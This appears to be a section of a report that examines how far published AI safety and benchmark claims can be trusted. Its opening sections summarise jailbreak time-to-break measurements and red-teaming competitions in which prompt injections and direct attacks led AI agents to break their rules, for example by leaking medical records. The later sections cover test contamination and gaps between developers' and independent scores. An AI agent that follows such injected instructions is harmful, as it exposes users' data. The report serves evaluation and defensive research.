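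Other comparisons also show uneven protection. AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a 2025 competition, capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defenses.

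Jailbreaking a model is also difficult mainly for the first attacker. The 10-minute break used a vulnerability that was already public, while the 7-hour one required a new jailbreak. If the company doesn't fix a flaw, later attackers can copy the work with little effort. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that a public jailbreak for its predecessor worked without any changes. Low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. A long time-to-break therefore protects the public only if the company also finds and fixes breaks quickly.

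### Red-teaming competitions

Competitions test many companies' models under the same rules. AISI and several AI companies sponsored the largest one in 2025, which ran for a month in March and April on a platform owned by the company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou and others, reports the results. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, for example by leaking another person's medical records. The competition covered 22 models and 44 scenarios and offered $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers repeatedly got every model to commit every type of violation.

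In these results, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The average success rate per user session was 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for prompt injections. Attackers achieved 100% of the violation types. All of these figures are correct, so a company's "attack success rate" means little unless the reader knows what was counted.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants usually had to hide the attack from the user as well as make the agent do something harmful, so the results aren't comparable with the earlier competition's.

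This 17-fold difference matters to a customer choosing between models, but no model resisted every attack. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so there is no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. The setup may overstate the danger in real use, because participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, which may not be how customers use them.

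The organizers have since repeated the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026 and describes a newer three-week bounty on agents as companies deploy them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. On chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. At those rates, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on Astra and 12 on Neon, but these estimates are rough because they assume attempts are independent, which isn't fully true.

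### How the wording decides the verdict

A single test can refute one claim about a safeguard and support another. One successful jailbreak refutes the claim that a model "resists jailbreaks", taken literally. "No universal jailbreak found in N hours" describes past testing, so a later break doesn't make it false. A test that breaks a safeguard can even support the claim that it "makes attacks harder", if the break took much longer than it would have without the safeguard. Anthropic has made claims of all three types.

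| Statement | Type of claim | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The approach "effectively defends against universal jailbreaks" (Sharma and colleagues) | Resistance | False if read as covering all attackers, since the public challenge produced a universal jailbreak within a week |
| Nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours (Sharma and colleagues) | Record of effort | Still true |
| The classifiers blocked over 95% of generated attacks (Anthropic) | Average on a fixed list | Still true of that list, with little bearing on adaptive attacks |
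| Remaining jailbreaks "require far more effort to discover" (Anthropic) | Cost of attack | Probably true |
| The new systems give "robust protection against universal jailbreak attempts" (Cunningham and colleagues) | Resistance | Too broad, since experts broke the two-stage system |
| No attack answered all eight questions on the production system (Cunningham and colleagues) | Record of effort | Still true of that bounty |

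The claim that Anthropic's classifiers make its models harder to break is only "probably true" because Anthropic hasn't published how long experts take to break the same model with and without them. The best evidence is indirect. AISI credits the progress it measured to extra layers of protection at several companies, and names Anthropic's classifiers as an example.

The meaning of "universal" has also changed. Sharma and colleagues defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions, but the bounty required answers to all ten. Cunningham and colleagues define it as one that works on "a majority", but their main result is about attacks that get answers to all eight. If a majority were enough, and an answer passed with half the detail, the nine best reports from the first bounty would arguably count as universal jailbreaks. The one high-risk vulnerability in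 the production system would too, since it yielded answers to at least six of the eight questions.

Grading jailbreaks by severity would avoid some of these disputes. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

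### What companies control

Companies decide much of what these tests measure. In the first Anthropic bounty, only four reports included an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 included an answer to the easiest. If Anthropic had left out a few of the hardest questions, testers might have found a universal jailbreak. Testers' access also varies. Anthropic described its system's design to the bounty hunters and let most of them revise a report after feedback, which an ordinary attacker couldn't expect.

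Some of the evidence is also private. Sharma and colleagues left out certain details of their method for security reasons. AISI doesn't name the two systems in its 40-fold comparison, so readers can't use it to check a particular company's claim. These precautions are sensible but leave outsiders relying on the testers' summaries.

Companies also update their safeguards after each finding, so a published test result, good or bad, may not apply to the version customers now use. The only remedy is to keep testing new versions, but outside testers can't count on getting them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) cited a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI their latest models until US authorities had tested them. The models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, were already on sale.

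## New test questions and checks for contamination

Contamination can inflate a model's test score. Most well-known tests are public, and developers train language models on text from across the web, so questions and answers easily get into the training data. The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and test the same models on both the old and new questions.

### Three explanations for a gap

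Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the gap between an old and a new test into three parts. In terms of accuracy, their formula is

A_old − A_new = (A_old − A₁) + (A₁ − A₂) + (A₂ − A_new)

Here A₁ is the accuracy a model would have on an unlimited supply of fresh questions like the old ones, and A₂ is the same for questions like the new ones. The first bracket is mostly the accuracy gained from earlier exposure to the old questions, since the model may have memorized them or its developers may have kept adjusting it until it did well on them. The second bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two sets, and the third is luck in the choice of new questions.

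Luck is the easiest part of a score gap to estimate. It rarely changes a score by more than 1 point on a test of 10,000 questions, or by more than about 2.5 points on a test of 1,000. The effects of familiarity and difficulty are much harder to separate, because a single gap shows only their sum.

### New photographs for old tests

Recht and his co-authors rebuilt two standard image tests as closely as they could. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures from the larger collection the originals came from. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 new pictures uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. They also followed the original labeling instructions.

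Every classifier did worse on the new pictures, by more than chance would explain. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Familiarity was the natural suspect, because researchers had spent nearly a decade tuning classifiers on the same test pictures. In that case the newest classifiers, which had the most tuning behind them, should have fallen furthest, and the ranking should have changed. But the ranking stayed almost the same, and the newer classifiers generally fell less. On CIFAR-10 the most accurate one fell 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older kind of method fell 12.5 points, from 85.6% to 73.1%. A straight line summarizes the CIFAR-10 results well:

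new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

Each point of progress on the old test was therefore worth about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet it was worth about 1.1. Falls tend to shrink as scores approach 100%, so the small falls at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking are weaker evidence than they look. The stable ranking is harder to reconcile with years of tuning to particular pictures. The same team had seen a similar pattern a year earlier, with falls of 4 to 10 points that were smaller for newer models, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) report in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*

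The 2019 paper concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder. When the team used only the easiest pictures from its pool, the classifiers almost exactly matched their original ImageNet scores.

This was puzzling, because the team had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets. They showed paid workers grids of pictures and asked them to pick out, say, the goldfish. The share of workers who pick a picture is its *selection frequency*, a rough measure of how easy it is to recognize. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, the team made sure 40% of the new ones did too.

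Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in this matching. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so the frequencies were noisy. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their pictures for quality, but the new candidates came from an unfiltered pool that probably contained many unclear pictures. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a new candidate than for an ImageNet picture.

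Engstrom and his co-authors compare this to sorting coins. Suppose someone flips each coin in a pile of fair coins and a pile of two-headed coins ten times, then keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. The kept fair coins match the two-headed ones so far, but they won't on the next ten flips. Here the winner's curse also affects the people doing the re-examination.

In a simplified model of the process, n is the number of workers per picture and k describes the spread of difficulty in the pool. A share n / (n + k) of the new set has the intended difficulty, and the rest is as hard as the unfiltered pool. With n = 10 and k = 4, about 29% of the new set is effectively unfiltered. With 40 workers per picture, this would fall to 9%.

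Engstrom and colleagues then showed both sets to new workers, 40 for each picture. In the original data, the new pictures had looked slightly easier than the old ones, with an average selection frequency of 73% against 71%. In the new data they were clearly harder, at 80.7% against 85.2%. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of an 11.7-point fall unexplained.

Harder pictures therefore account for roughly 70% of the fall. The rest could reflect familiarity or some other difference between the sets. Recht and his co-authors had attributed the fall to harder pictures from the start, but readers could easily take their headline figure as the amount by which the old scores were inflated, which would overstate the inflation about threefold. Effects reported by re-examinations can also shrink when they are re-examined, for the same statistical reasons as the original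 claims.

### New arithmetic problems for language models

Language models are at greater risk than image classifiers, because their training data may contain the test itself. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created GSM1k to closely match GSM8K, the test of grade-school word problems. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model, so that no model's training data could leak into them.

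The team began with 2,108 problems. It asked a second group of people to solve each one and discarded those where the answers differed. After a further quality check, it removed more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

It then ran several checks on whether the two tests were equally hard:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
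- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both tests.

These checks are better than most, though none is very sensitive. The timed test had too few people to detect a modest difference in difficulty, and language models that old are poor at such problems. If anything, the new problems were slightly easier, which would hide some inflation.

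Between April and July 2024 the team tested a wide range of models, and the largest drop on the new problems was about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all, and some Claude models did slightly better.

For a model that scores 80%, chance alone can move a result on 1,205 problems by about 2.3 points, and the old score has a similar margin. A 2-point fall in one model could therefore be chance, but similar falls in nearly every model from one developer are hard to explain that way.

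Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did substantially worse on GSM1k. We would expect this, because a leaderboard that counts GSM8K scores favors models tuned to GSM8K.

Even the models with large gaps between their old and new scores could do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems, so its old score had exaggerated its ability. But it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model over 25 times its size.

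### Why strong models show small gaps

At least two things could explain why the leading models lost so little. Their developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models may be able to solve the problems whether or not they have seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a noticeable gap, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from contamination.

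Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a model can solve a share p of fresh questions and has memorized a share m of the old test, regardless of difficulty. Then

old score = p + m(1 − p)

and the gap is m(1 − p). If the model has memorized 20% of the test and can solve half of fresh questions, its score is inflated by 10 points. If it can solve 95% of them, the inflation is only 1 point.

A small gap therefore shows that a score is about right, but not that the model never saw the test. By June 2024 the top models scored over 95% on GSM8K, so memorization could have added at most a few points to their scores. The same models could have much larger gaps on a harder test.

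### Familiarity without copying

To look for signs of memorization, Zhang and his co-authors measured how likely each model was to generate the old questions word for word. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token of a text, given the tokens before it. For a question with c characters, the measure is

(1/c) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A value closer to zero means that the text is more predictable to the model, which can be a sign that the text was in its training data. Models for which the old questions were more predictable tended to have larger gaps, but the link was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would mean that the two orderings agreed perfectly).

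Math-Shepherd, one of the models with the largest gaps, assigned fairly low probability to the text of the old questions. Its training used computer-generated data to reward correct steps, and Zhang and his co-authors suspect that this passed on GSM8K's reasoning without the questions themselves. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although they assigned high probability to the old questions and their public training data contained a few of them.

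A developer can inflate a score without training on the test questions, for instance by collecting very similar problems for training or by releasing whichever version of a model scored best. Removing exact copies of the test questions from the training data would not prevent either practice.

### Searching the training data

Searching large collections of training text for old test questions takes less work than writing a thousand new ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built a search engine for exact strings and used it to look for questions from 24 tests. They cut each question into overlapping stretches of 50 characters, one starting at each word. If at least 80% of the stretches appeared somewhere in a collection, they counted the question as contaminated.

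| Test | The Pile (text up to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | Web crawl of early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge exam) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

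Contamination rates vary so much between collections that the 27.7% figure for MMLU applies only to a model trained on DCLM-baseline. On small tests, a few questions can also change the rate a lot. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so its 10% rate represents three questions.

Xu and colleagues describe these rates as a strong signal that many recent results may overestimate models' abilities. They may well be right, but the study measured overlap, not its effect on any model's score. A developer may have filtered out the copies before training, or a model may have forgotten a question it was trained on or been able to answer it without that training. The question appeared without the answer in about 11% of matches in DCLM-baseline and about 30% in the web crawl.

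The formula above can be used to estimate roughly how much contamination could raise a score. In DCLM-baseline, the question and answer appeared together, in the test's own format, in about 83% of matches across all the tests. If the same held for MMLU, the whole collection would contain about 23% of the exam with answers. A model that was trained on all of it, remembered every one of those answers, and could solve 80% of new questions would score 0.23 × 20, or about 4.6 points, higher.

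The true figure could also be higher, because an exact search misses reworded and translated questions. The search found almost none of GSM8K in the two older collections, yet some models tested in 2024 had gaps of several points. Those models may have trained on other text, but a clean search result doesn't guarantee a sound score.

### Contaminating models on purpose

Experimenters can measure inflation directly by training a model on the test and comparing it with a copy trained only on other material. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with six mathematics and science tests. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on worked solutions from a stronger model. Its average score was 38.4% after training on other questions and 47.2% when half of the test questions were added,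 an inflation of 8.8 points. The inflation was 7.4 points for a similar model from Meta.

In a second experiment, they took four models that already reasoned well and trained them only on test questions. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. The baseline was the same models before this extra training, so some of the rise could be ordinary learning.

These figures show what a developer could gain by cheating. Accidental contamination probably adds less, since a model is less likely to learn a question that appears once among trillions of words of training data. Wang and his co-authors cite work by Bordt and others in which the effect faded as a model's initial training continued.

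The effect of contamination doesn't always fade. After the first experiment, the researchers trained the contaminated Qwen model further by trial and error, rewarding correct answers to other questions. It still scored about 5 points higher than a model that had the same further training but had never seen the test.

### Why contamination is hard to detect

Outsiders rarely have a commercial model's training data, so they look for traces of memorization in its behavior. Most detectors assume that a model is more confident about text it trained on. Accuracy here is the chance that a detector rates a random question from the training data as more suspicious than a random one from outside it, so 50% is no better than guessing.

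Wang and colleagues tried ten detectors on the Qwen model. The best one scored 89% right after the contamination, but further training on other questions reduced this to 80%. A simpler detector, which uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its own answers, fell from 75% to 61%.

The researchers traced much of this to *clipping*, which keeps training stable by ignoring updates that would change the model too much. According to their analysis, clipping makes the model's confidence on unseen questions catch up with its confidence on the memorized ones. When they removed clipping, the simpler detector's accuracy fell only to 73%. A developer who uses this standard method could therefore hide contamination without meaning to.

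Detection was even harder in the four models that already reasoned well. The detector that had reached 89% scored between 52% and 66% on these models, and most others were close to guessing. Training on the test had made the models more confident about similar questions they had not been trained on, so the difference that detectors rely on had mostly disappeared.

This also makes contamination harder to define. If practicing on half of a test makes a model better at the other half, some of what it learned is real skill. New questions are still the best way to measure how much.

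### Rewording old questions

Some testers try to save the cost of new questions by rewording old ones. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, examined 20 ways of doing this, including synonyms, added typing errors, translation and entirely new questions based on the old ones. They contaminated ten models on purpose and measured two things:

- *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewording.
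- *Resistance* is the share of reworded questions on which a model gets the same result before and after contamination.

A good method needs to score high on both fidelity and resistance, but none did. Light edits left the questions' difficulty mostly unchanged but did little to block memorization. On MMLU, the unchanged test had a resistance of 85.2% under heavy contamination, and the most resistant method that tried to preserve meaning raised this only to 88.9%. That method's fidelity was 68.6%, so nearly a third of the results changed even for a clean model.

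Heavy rewording can also introduce errors. One method turned "At what age can you vote?" into a long question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Methods that generated new questions from old ones resisted contamination much better, but they changed about a quarter to a third of the results for an uncontaminated model.

This weakens a popular argument that a model is uncontaminated if rewording the questions doesn't lower its score. In *MATHCONSTRUCT*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used that check on their set of 121 competition problems, which ask for a mathematical object such as a matrix with certain properties. They had GPT-4o reword the problems, and the scores of 12 models hardly changed.

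The largest difference was 4.0 points, for OpenAI's o1-mini, with a margin of error of 3.6. On its own this would be statistically significant, but Balunović and colleagues ran the same test on 12 models. If none were contaminated and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. After correcting for this, they no longer counted the difference as significant.

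Their conclusion that contamination was minimal is plausible, partly because they had also changed many of the problems from the original competition versions. But seven of the 12 models had initially scored below 8%, so their scores had little room to fall. For the other five, the results from deliberately contaminated models suggest that light rewording could have preserved most of any benefit from memorization.

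### Splitting a test by date

A model can't have memorized a question written after its training data ended, a date known as its *training cutoff*. If a test adds new questions every month, testers can compare a model's accuracy on questions written before and after the cutoff. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, works this way, and its paper reports a clear drop in accuracy after the cutoff for some models.

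The method needs no access to the training data and is easy to repeat, but it assumes that questions stay equally hard over time. Harder questions after the cutoff will make a clean model appear contaminated, while easier ones may hide contamination. Comparing models with different cutoffs helps, because contamination should make each model's scores drop at its own cutoff, while a change in difficulty should affect all the models at the same date.

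In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found another weakness. They had a language model write 1,643 difficult questions based on mathematics and physics papers spread over 26 months, then gave them to eight models with known training cutoffs. The models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. The researchers suggest that later papers may include more trivial results, which make for easier questions.

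They then turned the abstracts of 400 of the papers into fill-in-the-blank questions and tested three of the models on them. This time all three scored lower on papers from after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. In a similar experiment on an earlier collection of papers, scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Having trained on an abstract helps a model fill in its missing words much more than it helps the model derive a result in several steps.

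Rewording problems could also remove an existing decline. The team had a language model rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on original problems published after their cutoffs, but they showed no clear decline on the rewritten ones.

The clearest evidence came from OLMo 2, a model with public training data. The team chose 40 papers known to be in that data and used a statistical method to estimate which training documents most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for the model-written questions. *Test of Time* acknowledges that a test can therefore show no decline even when the model trained on its source material.

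This seems to conflict with the finding that rewording does little against contamination. The results probably differ because the two studies involved different kinds of exposure. Sun and his co-authors trained models directly on the test questions, sometimes three times, while the models in *Test of Time* had at most been trained on the source material among a huge amount of other text. Rewording may help only when a model has memorized the material weakly.

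The absence of a decline is still mildly reassuring for someone who only wants to know whether a score is inflated. If models do no better on questions from papers they could have read, having read them probably didn't add much to their scores. The absence of a decline is much weaker evidence about whether the developer kept the test out of the training data.

### SWE-bench and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software faults, is open to contamination and faulty marking. Its tasks come from public software projects, so the correct repairs are usually public as well. Xu and his co-authors found at most one of 500 SWE-bench tasks in any of the collections for which they list results. This is weak evidence that models haven't memorized the answers, because the search was for the text of the problem, and a model could have learned the repair from the project's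 later code without seeing that text.

Contamination can only inflate a score, while a faulty test can lower it. An automatic check might, for example, require a particular function name that the task never mentions, and so reject a correct repair. If a share f of the tasks has this fault, a clean model that can solve a share p of all tasks will score only

(1 − f) × p

With p = 80% and f = 10%, it scores 72%. Now suppose it has also memorized the official repairs for 10% of the tasks, spread evenly. Those repairs pass even the faulty checks, so its score becomes

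0.9 × (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) + 0.1 × 0.1 = 74.8%

Memorization has added 2.8 points, but the score is still 5.2 points below the model's real ability. So finding contamination doesn't by itself show that a published score is too high overall.

Faulty tasks and contamination also interact. A model that hasn't seen the official fix can pass a faulty task only by guessing an unstated requirement, but a model that has memorized the fix passes easily. As models improve and solve nearly all of the sound tasks, the remaining differences between their scores depend increasingly on memorization and luck. In this example, any score well above 90% would be a sign of contamination.

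Replacing the test with new tasks removes the benefit of memory, but the new tasks may be harder or have faulty checks of their own. A lower score on the replacement test could therefore have the same three explanations as the drop in ImageNet scores, or it could come from faulty checks.

### The gaps by model group and date

New tests also go out of date. Zhang and his co-authors kept GSM1k private at first but committed to publishing it by June 2025, after which developers could train on it as easily as on the original. The best model in the main MathConstruct results scored 60.5%, and by September 2025 GPT-5 had reached 82.0%. The gaps below therefore describe the models tested at the time and may not apply to newer ones.

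| Comparison | Models | Date of study | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 pictures | Image classifiers | 2019 | Down 3 to 15 points |
| New ImageNet pictures | Image classifiers | 2019 | Down 11 to 14 points |
| New ImageNet pictures, corrected for difficulty | Image classifiers | 2020 | Down about 3.6 points |
| New grade-school problems (GSM1k) | Phi, Mistral and some other open models | 2024 | Down by up to 8 points |
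| New grade-school problems (GSM1k) | Leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models | 2024 | Little or no change |
| Reworded competition problems (MathConstruct) | 12 language models | 2025 | Almost no change; o1-mini down 4 points, within chance |
| Model-written science questions, after the cutoff against before | 8 language models | 2025 | Up 2.2 points |
| Fill-in-the-blank questions, after the cutoff against before | 3 language models | 2025 | Down 0.7 to 2.3 points |

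## Developers' reported scores against independent runs

New questions test whether a model can do more than repeat old answers. A more basic check is whether outsiders get the same score as the developer on the old questions. Researchers check this by comparing *matched pairs*, which are two scores for the same model on the same test, one from its developer and one from an outsider. The gap is the developer's score minus the outsider's, so it is positive when the developer reported the higher score.

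When a developer reports a higher score than an independent run, the gap alone doesn't show who was right. The developer may have exaggerated, or the outside evaluator may have tested the model badly. Many pairs of scores also turn out not to be comparable, because the two parties used different versions of the model or ran the test differently.

### Eight models on one science test

Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, compared developers' reported scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

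| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Standard error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
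| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

For each model, Epoch divided the gap by the standard error. A result beyond about 2 in either direction would have been statistically significant, but none went beyond 1. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

This is weak evidence about any single developer. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a gap has to exceed 5.3 points to count as significant. If a developer had inflated its score by 3 points, the method would have detected it only about one time in five.

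The average gap across the eight models is more informative. Developers' scores are 0.7 points higher than Epoch's on average, with a rough 95% interval of −1.2 to +2.5 based on Epoch's standard errors. An average inflation of 5 points on this test is therefore very unlikely.

Six of the eight developers' scores were higher than Epoch's. If each direction were equally likely, at least six would be higher about 14% of the time. Mistral doesn't really belong in the count, because it never published a score and Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Without Mistral, six of the seven developers' scores are higher, and the average gap is +1.1. Developers' scores may run slightly high, but seven models are too few to establish that.

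### A larger collection of pairs

In *About This Project* (2026), Sam Donahue, a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), reports a much bigger gap. Donahue combined public collections of scores from Artificial Analysis (a company that tests models independently), Epoch, and LLM Stats (which gathers developers' own figures). The three collections held about 7,700 scores but yielded only 194 usable pairs, on 15 tests. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, and SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55.

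Individual gaps varied widely around that average. For 194 independent pairs, an interval of this width implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, more than twice the average. The gaps are also skewed toward large positive values, so a minority of pairs probably raises the average, and the typical gap is probably smaller than 5 points.

The project's pages disagree on some details. SPAR's *How We Built This* gives the example of a model called MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% in its developer's run and 83.5% in an independent one, and describes this 0.2-point gap as typical of the overall mean. The description is probably a mistake, since the project's two other pages both give a mean of 5.0, and 0.2 lies far outside the published interval.

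The pages also give different p-values, 0.29 and 0.13, for the comparison between US and Chinese developers. The second comes from a rank-based test, so the values may differ only because the methods do. Neither is statistically significant, and Donahue's conclusion that the data show no regional difference holds with either. But the gaps vary so much that a real difference of 2 or 3 points between the two countries could easily go undetected.

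The direction of Donahue's result is more reliable than the exact figures. He used language models to match model and test names across the three collections, and a single model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the verification. His own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias toward reasoning versions of models and arbitrary thresholds for outliers.

### Why the two results may differ

Both studies could be right. GPQA Diamond is simple to run because its questions are fixed and each has four possible answers, one of them correct. Donahue's other tests may give testers more choices that affect the score. His MiMo example compares two GPQA Diamond scores, and the tiny gap between them fits Epoch's results.

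The independent evaluators also had different aims from the developers. Artificial Analysis runs every model in a standardized way so that customers can compare them, while a developer usually wants to show the best its model can do. Donahue graded each pair of scores by how closely the procedures matched, with the lowest grade for pairs whose methods openly differed. Some of the 5 points may therefore reflect different procedures rather than exaggeration.

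*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger collection of about 102,000 results. Where more than one party had reported a model's result on a test, the results differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of cases. They differed by that much in 51.9% of 181 narrower groups, in which different organizations had reported the same measure. The rate of disagreement therefore depends heavily on which cases are counted, and neither rate shows who reported the higher score.

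Readers usually can't tell what caused a particular gap, because developers leave out the settings they used. Reuel and her co-authors examined 180 combinations of model and test that had results from both developers and outsiders, checking for the basic details needed to repeat a run, such as the limit on answer length. Outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these details on average, and developers had supplied none.

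### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original math problems that Epoch created. In December 2024, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that the company's unreleased o3 model could score over 25%. Epoch tested the public version in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The difference is about four standard errors, so chance isn't a plausible explanation.

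Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimized the public version of o3 more for speed and real-world use than the version shown in December. ARC Prize, which had tested the earlier version on its own reasoning puzzles, called the released o3 "a different model" and said that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* that the released version also did significantly worse on ARC Prize's puzzles, so the drop wasn't unique to Epoch's way of testing.

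Epoch AI's documentation of the test, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, lists three more possible reasons. OpenAI may have used a more powerful *scaffold* (the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools), more computing power, or a different set of questions.

Differences in computing probably contributed to the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3. In November 2025 Epoch raised its limit tenfold, to 1 million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly reaching the old one, which implies a limit of about 100,000 when it tested o3. OpenAI's December 2024 chart also included a lower score of about 7%, presumably for a single attempt at each problem. That score is close to Epoch's result.

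The choice of questions can't account for the whole gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3. OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems and Epoch a later set of 290. Epoch's score of 10% means o3 answered about 29 problems correctly. Even if all 29 had been among the original 180, o3 would have scored only about 16% on that set.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about this arrangement, and Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role. Critics could reasonably worry that OpenAI might train on the problems, although an Epoch employee said the company had verbally agreed not to. But training on them would probably have raised o3's score in Epoch's run too, so it is a poor explanation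 for the difference between the two scores.

The 25% score was probably accurate for a system that customers never received. As a forecast of the released product's score, it was off by a factor of about two and a half.

### How far settings alone can move a score

The o3 case mixes several causes, but Epoch AI has also tested the effect of changing one setting at a time. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% depending on the prompt and randomness settings, a difference that could be due to chance on such a short test. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

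The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Anyone can host an open model, and Epoch found that some hosts returned errors or cut answers short. One host ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so the model did equally well at all three levels. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on one agent test depending on which of two interfaces the tester uses.

Most of these faults lower a score, since a lost answer usually earns no marks. They are also worse for newly released models, which independent testers rush to measure. When a developer's score is higher than an independent one, part of the gap is therefore likely to come from the tester's errors rather than the developer's exaggeration.

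Developers also have infrastructure problems. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved.

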